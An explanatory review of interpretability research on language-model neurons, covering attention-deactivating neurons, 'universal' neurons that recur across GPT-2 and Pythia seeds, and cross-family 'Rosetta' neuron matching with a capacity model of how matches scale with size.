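*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It identifies ten entropy neurons in each model and finds that the base and post-trained versions share most of them, with very similar weight measurements. The paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. But they could be active more often or more strongly after post-training, which a comparison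 of weights wouldn't detect.

### How neurons switch attention heads off

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head can't attend to nothing, but it can put most of its attention on a token that contributes very little. In GPT-2, the BOS token can serve this purpose. It comes first and can attend only to itself, so the head receives the same information from it whatever the text.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in the median attention head of GPT-2 medium, the output from the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. If such a head increases its attention on BOS from 50% to 90%, the share left for the other tokens falls from 50% to 10%. Their contribution becomes five times smaller, while the relative attention among them stays the same.

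A neuron in an earlier layer can cause this shift if its output weights make the head's query vector at the current position match the BOS token's key vector more closely, which raises the BOS token's attention score. Raising that score by 2.2 multiplies the odds of attending to BOS by 9, enough to move attention from 50% to 90%. A neuron that raises the score this way is an attention deactivation neuron, while one that lowers it makes the head more active.

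To find candidates, the team calculated from the weights how strongly each neuron would raise or lower a head's BOS score. They then tested neuron 4.3594, the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for head 5.0 (head 0 in layer 5). They removed the neuron's contribution only from the input to that head at the current position. This method, called path ablation, excludes effects that reach the head through other components. They used only positions in the second half of the context because attention can behave unusually when little text is available.

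When the neuron's activation was positive, removing its contribution reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the head's output, so the neuron had been suppressing the head. The team gives five more examples of neurons that activate or deactivate heads, including three neurons in layer 14 that act on the same head in layer 15. These experiments show the effect on individual heads but don't measure how much it changes the model's predictions.

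Attending to BOS does not switch off every head, either. The figure of 19.4 is the median across heads, and a head with a larger BOS output would add a constant vector to the residual stream.

Gurnee and colleagues report these neurons only in GPT-2 medium. In a model with rotary position encoding, the same neuron could affect a head differently at different positions, because the rotation between the query and the BOS key depends on the distance between them. A neuron that quiets a head near the start of a text might have less effect, or the opposite effect, later in the text.

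## How many neurons recur when only the random seed changes?

At the usual threshold, between 1% and 6% of the neurons in small GPT-2 and Pythia models have a close counterpart in models that differ only in their random seed. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal. The share depends on the definition of a counterpart.

### Excess correlation

The team ran the same text through five models and compared every neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they computed

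excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with any neuron − best correlation with any mixed neuron)

Each mixed neuron is a random weighted sum of the activations in one layer. If a neuron's best correlations with neurons in the four models average 0.81 and its best correlations with mixed neurons average 0.21, its excess correlation is 0.60.

A mixed layer carries the same information as the original, since the mixing can be undone, but it no longer has a separate neuron for each pattern. The baseline therefore rules out high correlations that arise only because there are many candidates (nearly 100,000 neurons per model in GPT-2 medium) or because a signal runs through a whole layer, where almost any combination of neurons would pick it up. A real one-to-one match disappears when the neurons are mixed. For example, if a layer had 4,096 unrelated and equally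 variable neurons, and one of them were a perfect counterpart, its correlation of 1 would fall to about 0.06 for the best mixture.

The mixing doesn't test whether matches depend on training. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a related method, which pairs neurons from different model families if each is the other's best match. Untrained networks produced very few pairs. In trained networks, shuffling the text positions of one model left only 20 to 100 pairs, although even the smallest models had about 40,000 neurons. Such matches therefore require both training and similar responses to the same text.

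### The counts in GPT-2 and Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, cut into passages of 512 tokens. Comparing two GPT-2 medium models means computing about 9.7 billion correlations. They kept running sums for each pair of neurons because storing all the activations was impractical. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

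| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

Gurnee and colleagues report 1.23% for GPT-2 medium, including in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, but 1,253 of 98,304 neurons is 1.27%. The difference doesn't affect their conclusions.

GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, although it has fewer than half as many neurons in total. The team suggests that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size can't be the only factor, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third of its share of universal neurons. These two models differ in training text, position encoding, dropout and several other respects, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. The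 repeated training runs of *PolyPythias* would allow the same test on models that are similar apart from their size.

The team acknowledges that there is no principled reason to set the threshold at exactly 0.5. In later results for GPT-2 small, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the number of universal neurons by almost five.

A neuron that has a counterpart in one model usually has one in the others too. For universal neurons, the gap between the best-matching and worst-matching of the four models averages only 0.105, which would be unlikely if the matches were accidents of particular pairs of models. But the method finds each neuron's best partner separately, so ten neurons in one model can all have the same partner in another. The number of different recurring patterns is therefore smaller than the number of universal neurons.

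### Which neurons are universal?

Most of the families from the earlier sections appear among the universal neurons of GPT-2. Token detectors are the most common, and prediction and suppression neurons dominate the later layers.

Two further groups are syntax neurons and semantic neurons. Syntax neurons activate on grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout the network. Semantic neurons respond to a topic or type of text. Gurnee and colleagues show one that activates in medical texts and others that respond most to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Many semantic neurons activate on any text that isn't in English. The team searched for semantic neurons using the Pile's labels for the source of each text and a set of topics they named by hand, and they expect to have missed many.

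The paper classifies only neurons that had already passed the universality threshold, and it gives no count for each family. Its finding that many universal neurons are token detectors therefore doesn't show what fraction of token detectors are universal. For example, 500 universal token detectors in GPT-2 medium would mean a recurrence rate of 50% if the model had 1,000 token detectors in total, but 5% if it had 10,000. Classifying all neurons first and then checking which have counterparts would give the rate.

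#### Matches at similar depths

A neuron's best match in another model tends to be in a layer at a similar depth. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons specialise by depth and suggest comparing only neighbouring layers in larger models to save computation.

However, the comparison covered all neurons, and almost 99% of those in GPT-2 medium aren't universal, so most of the matches are weak. Two models may represent text most similarly at equal depths because each block adds to what the earlier blocks have written. Even a neuron without a true counterpart would then have its closest match at about its own depth. The pattern is good evidence that layers at the same depth do similar work, but weaker evidence about individual neurons.

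#### Large weights and rare, strong activations

Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons also tend to have larger weights and strongly negative biases. The larger weights suggest that these neurons are useful, since weight decay penalizes large weights. Their pre-activation values are usually negative but occasionally very high, so they are active on few tokens.

Suppose a neuron's value before the activation function averages −3, with a standard deviation of 1, on almost all tokens, but averages 5 on one token in 1,000. The value is then positive on only about 0.2% of tokens, and its distribution has a skew of about 0.5 and a kurtosis of 6.6. The typical non-universal neuron has a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution.

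We would expect this of a neuron that responds to a single feature. Dravid and colleagues propose that such neurons would recur because models trained on similar text learn many of the same features. A neuron that mixes several features can combine them differently in each model. If a shared feature accounts for 70% of the variance of a neuron in each of two models and the rest is unrelated, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.7. With a baseline of 0.2, that is just enough to reach an excess correlation of 0.5.

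A high excess correlation doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to a common word that makes up one in 1,000 tokens and to an unrelated name that makes up one in 20,000. The name accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the neuron's activation. If a neuron in another model responds to the same common word but a different, equally rare name, the two neurons would still have a correlation of about 0.95.

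The measure may also favour selective neurons. Mixtures of thousands of activations tend towards a normal distribution, and a neuron that switches fully on for one token in 1,000 and is otherwise off can't have a correlation above about 0.11 with a normally distributed variable. With a baseline that low, a best correlation of 0.61 is enough for the neuron to count as universal, whereas a neuron with more evenly spread values could have a baseline of 0.4 and would then need 0.9. Real mixtures may not be normally distributed, because a few very active neurons can dominate them. Repeating the comparison with raw correlations would show how much of the difference comes from the baseline.

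### Why do universal neurons have near-duplicates?

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates within their own model. For example, several neurons may detect the same word, and 105 respond to the BOS token. This surprised Gurnee and colleagues, because one neuron with doubled output weights should be able to replace two. They list five possible explanations.

The first is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and so can favour spreading a large effect over several neurons. Suppose a neuron's squared input weights add up to 1 and its squared output weights to 9, for a total of 10. Two copies with the same input weights and half the output weights have the same combined effect, but their total is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. However, if the input and output weights both start at 1, duplication raises the total from 2 to 2.5, because the penalty counts the input weights twice. Weight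 decay can therefore explain duplicates only where the output weights are considerably larger than the input weights. The models' weights are public, so researchers could check this.

The second explanation is dropout, which encourages a model to keep spare copies of whatever it might lose. But these models apply dropout to the output of the whole MLP layer, not to individual neurons. Setting an entry of that output to zero removes every copy's contribution to it, so a second copy in the same layer provides no protection.

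The duplicates could also be neurons that were useful only earlier in training. They may instead be polysemantic, sharing one common feature but responding to different rare ones. Or they could form an ensemble in which each neuron detects the same feature with partly independent errors, which the team also suggests for neurons that promote or suppress years.

To narrow down the list, the team compared the neurons' weights and found very few exact duplicates. They see this as evidence for polysemantic neurons or an ensemble, since both require copies that differ. Universal neurons were much more similar to their nearest neighbours than other neurons were to theirs, so duplication may be uncommon outside this group. GPT-2 small had more duplication than the other two models.

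Some apparent duplicates also differ in a simpler way. Among neurons that detect the same letters, some respond mainly when the letters form a whole word, and others when they begin or continue a longer word. For "an", those cases would be "an", "anagram" and "Gigantism". These neurons seem to be duplicates only because the label groups the cases together.

Researchers could distinguish the remaining explanations by silencing the duplicate neurons one at a time and then together. If the duplicates are leftovers, silencing them should barely change the model's predictions. If they are polysemantic, silencing each one should cause errors on its own set of rare features. If they form an ensemble, the errors should all involve the shared feature and grow as more of the neurons are silenced.

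### Can a family recur without matching neurons?

Models can have a lot in common even if few of their neurons are universal. Suppose one model has a neuron for each of four unrelated features, while another has four neurons that each combine all four features in a different way. Both layers contain the same information, but no correlation between their neurons exceeds 0.5, so none would count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the 1–5% figure that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a model does.

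A family can also recur in the sense that every model has a similar share of these neurons at a similar depth. The best example is the shift from prediction to suppression neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 medium, which appears in all five models even though few of their neurons have close counterparts in the others.

Correlation can't show whether dead neurons recur across seeds, because a dead neuron's correlation with any other neuron is undefined. Even if 70% of the neurons in a layer died with every seed, none of them would count as universal. This doesn't affect the GPT-2 counts, because GELU activations are almost never constant, but it would matter for a similar study of OPT. Such a study would have to compare the share of dead neurons in each layer across seeds, but Meta released only one model of each size.

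In gated models, two neurons can do the same thing with activations of opposite sign. Their correlation is then −1, so a search for the highest positive correlation would miss the match. Since either sign is equally likely, this could hide about half of the true counterparts in any pair of gated models. Using the absolute value of the correlation would solve the problem.

### When do universal neurons appear during training?

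*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison at three points in the training of the five GPT-2 small models, using 5 million tokens of text. It also tried two other thresholds.

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | Universal at 0.5 | Universal at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
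| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the share of recurring neurons is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same architecture, probably because Nandan and colleagues judged each pair of models separately. For example, a neuron with excess correlations of 0.7, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.3 with the other four models averages just below 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues would not count it, but it passes in two of the four pairs. Most neurons are below the threshold, so judging pairs separately adds more neurons than it removes. The two teams also used different amounts of text. The figures therefore don't show that the share fell after 300,000 steps.

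Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early and increase steadily, but their first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training. By then, the share of universal neurons had reached 83% of its value at 300,000 steps. Growth also slowed, from 0.82 percentage points in the second quarter of training to 0.15 in the third. The study therefore shows that most universal neurons form in the first quarter, but not when within that quarter or in what order. Telling whether they appear within the first few thousand steps or accumulate gradually would require many checkpoints from the first quarter. Dravid and colleagues still list the emergence of universal neurons as a question for future work.

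Universal neurons usually stay universal. More than 80% were still universal at the next checkpoint, compared with the roughly 6% we would expect if universal neurons were chosen at random at each checkpoint. Persistence was above 90% in the last two layers, lowest in layers 2 to 5, and somewhat higher in the first layers.

The neurons may be even more stable than these figures suggest. At 200,000 steps, 58% of the universal neurons had an excess correlation between 0.5 and 0.6, so many could fall below the 0.5 threshold and count as lost even if their behaviour had hardly changed.

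However, a neuron could remain universal while changing its function if it gained a new counterpart in another model. The study compares different models at the same checkpoint, not the same neuron at different checkpoints. Correlating each neuron's activations at 100,000 steps with its activations at 300,000 steps would show directly whether it still responds to the same text.

### Do models depend more on universal neurons?

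Nandan and colleagues also tested whether universal neurons matter for predictions. When they set the activations of all universal neurons to zero, prediction error rose substantially. The predicted probabilities also moved substantially, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of P log(P/Q) over the vocabulary, averaged over positions, where P is a token's original probability and Q is its new probability.

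The paper reports that silencing all non-universal neurons, by contrast, caused minimal change. Taken literally, this means the team removed about 94% of the model's neurons, or some 34,800 of 36,864, with little effect. That is hard to believe, because Lad and colleagues found that when they removed a single layer from GPT-2 or Pythia, including its attention heads, the model usually lost between 5% and 28% of its prediction accuracy.

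The team may instead have silenced a smaller sample, since they also call the non-universal neurons controls. But they don't describe a control group of the same size, so the comparison can't support their conclusion that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

Even if the groups were the same size, the result would measure only the importance of an average neuron. Suppose silencing the universal neurons raised the prediction error by 1, while silencing the same number of other neurons raised it by 0.05. Non-universal neurons outnumber universal ones by more than 16 to 1, so if the effects added up, silencing all the non-universal neurons would raise the error by about 0.8. The two populations would then matter about equally, although an average universal neuron would matter 20 times as much as an average non-universal one.

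A fair control group would also need to match the universal neurons in layer and weight size. Nandan and colleagues did run the comparison separately for each layer, and silencing universal neurons had by far the largest effect in the first layer. This may reflect that layer's importance, since its output feeds into every later layer. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, and silencing a neuron with larger output weights generally removes more from the residual stream, whether or not the neuron has a counterpart in another model.

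A small subgroup could also account for much of the effect. In the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, many universal neurons respond to the BOS token, and attention heads often rely on that token when they have little to contribute. Setting these neurons to zero might disrupt attention at every later position, even if the other universal neurons mattered no more than average. Silencing one family at a time would test this, and Nandan and colleagues suggest that experiment for future work.

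## What happens to recurring neurons as models grow and differ in design?

In 2024, researchers didn't know whether larger models have fewer neurons in common. Gurnee and colleagues found a much smaller fraction of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small and suggested that size might be the reason. They also cited Bills and colleagues, who had found fewer neurons with good natural-language explanations in larger models. But two sizes of one design aren't enough to establish a trend, and Nandan and colleagues later studied only GPT-2 small.

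In 2026, Dravid and colleagues compared models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They found that larger models have more neurons in common, but that these neurons make up a smaller fraction of each model. This doesn't fully answer the 2024 question, because they compared models from different families rather than models that differ only in their random seed.

### Matching neurons across model families

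The method comes from research on image models. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) found neurons common to image models with different architectures, tasks and types of supervision, and named these neurons Rosetta neurons.

For the 2026 study, the team ran about 10 million tokens from the Pile through pairs of language models of roughly equal size and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as Rosetta neurons if each is the other's best match. The team used only base models, without post-training.

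| Families | Smallest models | Largest models | Sizes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OPT | 160M, 125M | 12B, 13B | 6 |
| OPT, Qwen2.5 | 1.3B, 1.5B | 30B, 32B | 5 |
| Pythia, GPT-2 | 160M, 124M | 1.4B, 1.5B | 3 |
| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 1.4B, 1.3B, 1.5B | 12B, 13B, 14B | 4 |
| OPT, Pythia, GPT-2 | 125M, 160M, 124M | 1.3B, 1.4B, 1.5B | 3 |

For the comparisons of three families, a neuron in one model had to have a match in both of the others.

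To compare models with different tokenizers, the team aligned their tokens using the bytes of the text. They divided the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary, then averaged each neuron's activations over the tokens in each piece. For example, if one tokenizer keeps "weather" as a single token and another splits it into "wea" and "ther", the whole word is one piece. A neuron in the second model with activations of 0 on "wea" and 6 on "ther" then has a value of 3 for that piece.

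This averaging can weaken real matches. A neuron's averaged value will vary with how the tokenizer splits a word, even if its response to the feature is constant. OPT and GPT-2 share a tokenizer, but every pair in the study includes Pythia or Qwen2.5, so the problem could affect all the comparisons.

### More matches, but a smaller fraction

The number of matches grew roughly as a power of model size:

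matches = c × N^α

N is the average number of neurons in the matched models, and c is a constant that depends on the families. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent of 1 would mean that matched neurons make up the same fraction of the model at every size.

With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has 50^0.6, or about 10.5, times as many matches. The matched fraction therefore falls to about a fifth (10.5/50) of its earlier value, for example from 5% to about 1%. An exponent of 0.5 would give 7 times as many matches, and an exponent of 0.7 about 15 times as many.

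The power laws fit the counts with R² values around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, and a curve with two adjustable parameters can easily fit three points that well. The similar exponents across comparisons are better evidence, but the five comparisons aren't independent because OPT and Pythia each appear in four of them.

The few matches found in untrained models, and in trained models after the team shuffled the text positions, didn't increase systematically with size, so the growth doesn't come simply from having more neurons to choose from. The team also tried counting two neurons as a match if each was among the other's several best matches. For Pythia and OPT, this produced more matches but similar exponents.

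The amount of text could matter more. The team varied it from 1,000 to 100 million tokens for Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B and found that the set of matched neurons became more stable as the text grew. They chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and compute. A feature that appears once in a million tokens occurs only about ten times in that sample. If larger models have more matching neurons for rare features, the sample might miss more of those neurons, and the true exponent could be higher.

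The power law also fits the earlier GPT-2 counts poorly. GPT-2 medium has 2.67 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so with an exponent of 0.6, it should have 80% more matches and a matched fraction about a third lower. Instead, it has almost a fifth fewer universal neurons, and their fraction is more than two-thirds lower. Gurnee and colleagues describe GPT-2 small as an outlier, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two studies also define a match differently.

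### What does a mutual best match measure?

Suppose two models have three neurons each, with the following correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A1 and B1 are each other's best match, so both are Rosetta neurons. A2 also correlates best with B1, but B1 correlates more strongly with A1, so A2 has no match. A3 and B3 match, although their correlation is only 0.25. If we used excess correlation instead, with a baseline of 0.2 for every neuron, A1 and A2 would both count as universal, but A3 would not.

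The rule therefore excludes some strong matches and can include weak ones. Dravid and colleagues don't report how strongly their matched neurons correlate, so we can't tell how many would pass the test for universal neurons. We also can't directly compare the fractions from the two methods.

Near-duplicates, which are common among universal neurons, also affect the two counts differently. If ten neurons in one model detect "weather" and only one does in the other, all ten can be universal, but only one can be a Rosetta neuron. If both models have ten, the number of Rosetta pairs depends on small differences between the duplicates.

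If each model has n duplicate neurons, a pair with one neuron from each model is a mutual best match when its correlation is the highest of the 2n − 1 correlations that involve either neuron. If the differences between correlations are random, each pair has a 1/(2n − 1) chance of being a mutual best match. There are n² pairs, so the expected number of matches is n²/(2n − 1), or about 5.3 for ten duplicates in each model.

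By the same formula, two models with 40,000 unrelated neurons each would have about 20,000 mutual best matches if all their correlations were independent noise, so the method needs a control. The shuffled models had only 20 to 100, so their chance correlations must be far from independent. A few neurons may be the best match for thousands of others, leaving most neurons without a mutual match.

This control can't show that the matched responses are specific. Two neurons that are both slightly more active in code than in prose could be each other's best match, and shuffling the text would remove that match too. Randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would keep the text aligned but break up individual neurons. The number of matches left would show how many the rule finds when neurons have no one-to-one counterparts.

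### Why might matches grow more slowly than models?

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a mathematical model of how a network divides its neurons among features, the patterns it needs to detect. The model ranks features by how much they reduce prediction error. The importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

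Each feature also has an isolation score, s. In the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly, s is the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else, including noise. At a score of 3, the feature accounts for three-quarters of the neuron's variance. The model assumes that the network sets these scores to maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm represents diminishing returns. Partly separating a badly mixed feature helps the network more than further cleaning up a feature that already has a neuron almost to itself. The solution is

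s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for all others.

Suppose β is 2 and the cutoff is at rank 100. Feature 10 then has a score of 99, feature 50 a score of 3 and feature 80 a score of about 0.6. If a neuron needs a score of at least 3 to match across models, 50 features qualify. With four times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to about rank 200, so 100 features qualify. The score of feature 10 also rises, from 99 to about 399. The number of matches only doubles because some of the added capacity makes existing neurons cleaner instead of isolating new features. In general, the number of matches grows as N^(1/β).

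Isolation makes matching easier because two neurons driven mostly by the same feature must behave alike. If a feature has the same score s in both models and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is s/(1 + s). This is 0.5 for a score of 1, 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.99 for a score of 99.

The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4. But the team did not measure β independently, and the model can produce any exponent below 1 with a suitable β, so the power law is not a strong test of the model. In simulations, the matching method recovered the predicted exponents, but the team had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore support the method but don't show that real networks divide their neurons this way.

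Several of the capacity model's assumptions are also uncertain. It assumes that both networks learn the same features with roughly the same importance, that any other features mixed into their neurons are unrelated, and that there are always more features than neurons. But Voita and colleagues attribute dead neurons in OPT to early layers having more neurons than patterns to detect. Both claims could be true if later layers have enough features to make up the difference, but the capacity model doesn't distinguish between layers. It also gives each well-isolated feature its own neuron, so it doesn't account for the near-duplicates in GPT-2.

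### Do matched neurons become more selective?

The capacity model also predicts that matched neurons become cleaner as models grow, while the rest become more mixed. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect.

They tested it using the kurtosis of a neuron's effects on the vocabulary, which is high if the neuron strongly affects only a small set of tokens. In Pythia, average kurtosis rose with model size for neurons with a match in OPT but stayed close to the value for a normal distribution for the rest. They found the same trend in OPT and Qwen2.5.

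Part of the rise could come from the models' width, because the same set of tokens stands out more in a wider residual stream. The invented neuron that raises 50 year tokens above a background of noise has a kurtosis of about 36. In a stream four times as wide, the noise would typically be half as large, and the kurtosis would rise to about 225 even though the neuron's effect on those tokens was unchanged.

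The low values for unmatched neurons don't rule this out, because a neuron without a clear set of tokens would have low kurtosis at any width. Comparing each neuron with random vectors doesn't help either, since those have a kurtosis of about 3 whatever the width. A better test would count the tokens that stand out from the noise and measure how strongly the neuron affects them.

In image models, the team tested the prediction without using kurtosis. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each sampled neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. As models grew, GPT-5.4 found such a feature for a larger fraction of matched neurons and a smaller fraction of unmatched ones. This supports the prediction, although a neuron's top 20 images may not show everything it responds to.

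#### A shift toward code and mathematics

The matched neurons in larger language models also respond more often to specialised text. For each matched neuron in Pythia, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages with the highest activations and sorted them by type of text. They scored each type by dividing its share of these passages by its share of all tokens. Code makes up about 12% of the tokens, so it would score 2 if it supplied 24% of the passages.

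In larger models, the scores for code and mathematics rose, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Extra code in the training data doesn't explain this shift in the Pythia models, because they were all trained on the same data. Random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons showed no similar shift. The Qwen2.5 results followed the same pattern.

This fits the capacity model, in which larger networks isolate features that are less important across the whole training set. But the categories are broad. All the text labelled as mathematics comes from one dataset, DM Mathematics, whose computer-generated exercises have a regular format. A neuron that responds to this format would count as a mathematics neuron even if it didn't distinguish between kinds of problem.

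#### One neuron for JavaScript

To test how specialised a matched neuron can be, the team chose one in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript. They used it to search CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript accounts for about 6% of the tokens, or 16 million. The team ranked all the functions by the neuron's average activation and took functions from the top of the ranking until they had 16 million tokens.

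They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the fraction of selected functions that are JavaScript with the fraction of all JavaScript functions that were selected. The matched neuron scored 0.98 out of a possible 1. An unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection.

The selected code was also useful for training. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 6.73 on JavaScript (lower is better). Further training on randomly selected code reduced it to 3.59. Training on code selected with the unmatched neuron reduced it to 3.23, and training on code selected with the matched neuron reduced it to 3.02, almost the same as the 3.01 from training on the correctly labelled JavaScript functions.

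The experiment demonstrates well that a single neuron can identify a narrow domain, especially since the team chose both neurons using the Pile rather than CodeSearchNet. It is much weaker evidence about matched neurons in general, because it compares only one matched neuron with one unmatched neuron. The unmatched neuron also responds to PHP and general web programming, which was apparently not evident from its strongest activations in the Pile.

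### Which neuron families drive the trend?

Dravid and colleagues group all matched neurons together instead of counting token detectors, positional neurons, prediction neurons and suppression neurons separately, so we can't tell from their results which families account for the trend. The kurtosis measurements don't identify the families either, because prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis.

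A single exponent could hide different changes in different types of neuron. Suppose a small model has 900 matched token detectors and 100 matched topic neurons. In a model with 50 times as many neurons, the token detectors increase fivefold to 4,500, perhaps because the vocabulary is limited, while the topic neurons increase sixtyfold to 6,000. The total rises from 1,000 to 10,500, consistent with an exponent of about 0.6. Topic neurons now make up a slightly larger share of the model's neurons, while the share that are token detectors has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

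Differences between small and large OPT models could also affect the number of matches. The larger models have more dead neurons, which can't have matches, and they lack the oscillating positional neurons of the smaller ones. Dravid and colleagues don't say how they treated dead neurons. If these made up 5% of a small OPT model and 30% of one with 50 times as many neurons, the number of live neurons would rise about 37-fold. If matches rose 10.5-fold, the exponent would be 0.65 for live neurons and 0.60 for all neurons. Dead neurons could therefore lower the exponent slightly, but they are unlikely to explain why it is so far below 1.

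It is hard to identify the matched neurons' families from their location. In Pythia, they are spread across many layers, with no consistent pattern across model sizes. In Pythia-6.9B, they are more concentrated in the early layers, where token detectors are common but so are other kinds of neurons. Researchers could separate the families' trends by applying each family's tests to the matched neurons at every model size and fitting an exponent for each family.

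### Gated models and mixtures of experts

Qwen2.5 is the only gated model family in the comparison. Its matches with OPT suggest that some individual neurons recur despite differences in activation function, position encoding, tokenizer and training data. But Dravid and colleagues define neurons using the formula for an ungated MLP and don't explain how they measured activations in Qwen2.5.

If the comparison used the full product of the two readings, negative activations may have hidden about half of the true matches with OPT, as they can between two gated models. If they hid the same share of matches at every size, this would halve the number of matches without changing the exponent. Using only the gate's activation would avoid the problem.

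The evidence on newer gated models is about kinds of neurons, not matches between individual neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found the shift from enrichment to depletion in 12 gated models by comparing weights within each model, so their result can't show whether a particular neuron has a counterpart in another model.

Training methods may matter as well as architecture. In the image experiments, the number of matches rose steadily with model size for DINOv2 but not for its successor, DINOv3. DINOv3's training adds constraints that keep its internal representations statistically similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that these constraints change how individual neurons represent features. They haven't tested this explanation, but the DINOv3 result shows that the power law doesn't hold for every transformer.

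Mixture-of-experts models, which replace an MLP layer with several smaller networks called experts, are another open case. A router sends each token to only a few experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons in these models are significantly less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP layers. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports a similar difference in small artificial models but leaves open whether it extends to large transformers. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds domain-specific neurons concentrated in a few experts.

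If the capacity model is right, neurons that mix fewer features should be easier to match. But routing could make matching harder, because different experts may handle the same feature in different contexts. Suppose one model has a single neuron that fires on all years, while another splits the years evenly between two experts, each with its own year neuron. If years are rare and all the neurons fire equally strongly, the correlation between the first model's neuron and either of the others is about √(1/2), or 0.71. If the years were split evenly among ten experts, it would be about √(1/10), or 0.32, and at most one of the ten neurons could be a mutual best match with the first model's neuron.

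Nobody seems to have matched individual neurons across mixture-of-experts models yet. Doing so would be feasible for models of moderate size. On eight A100 GPUs, Dravid and colleagues needed about half an hour to match a pair of models with around 100 million parameters and 24 hours for a pair with around 30 billion. A study of experts could also sum the activations of neurons with the same function before computing correlations. This would recover features that the router divides among experts, but it would match groups of neurons rather than individual ones.
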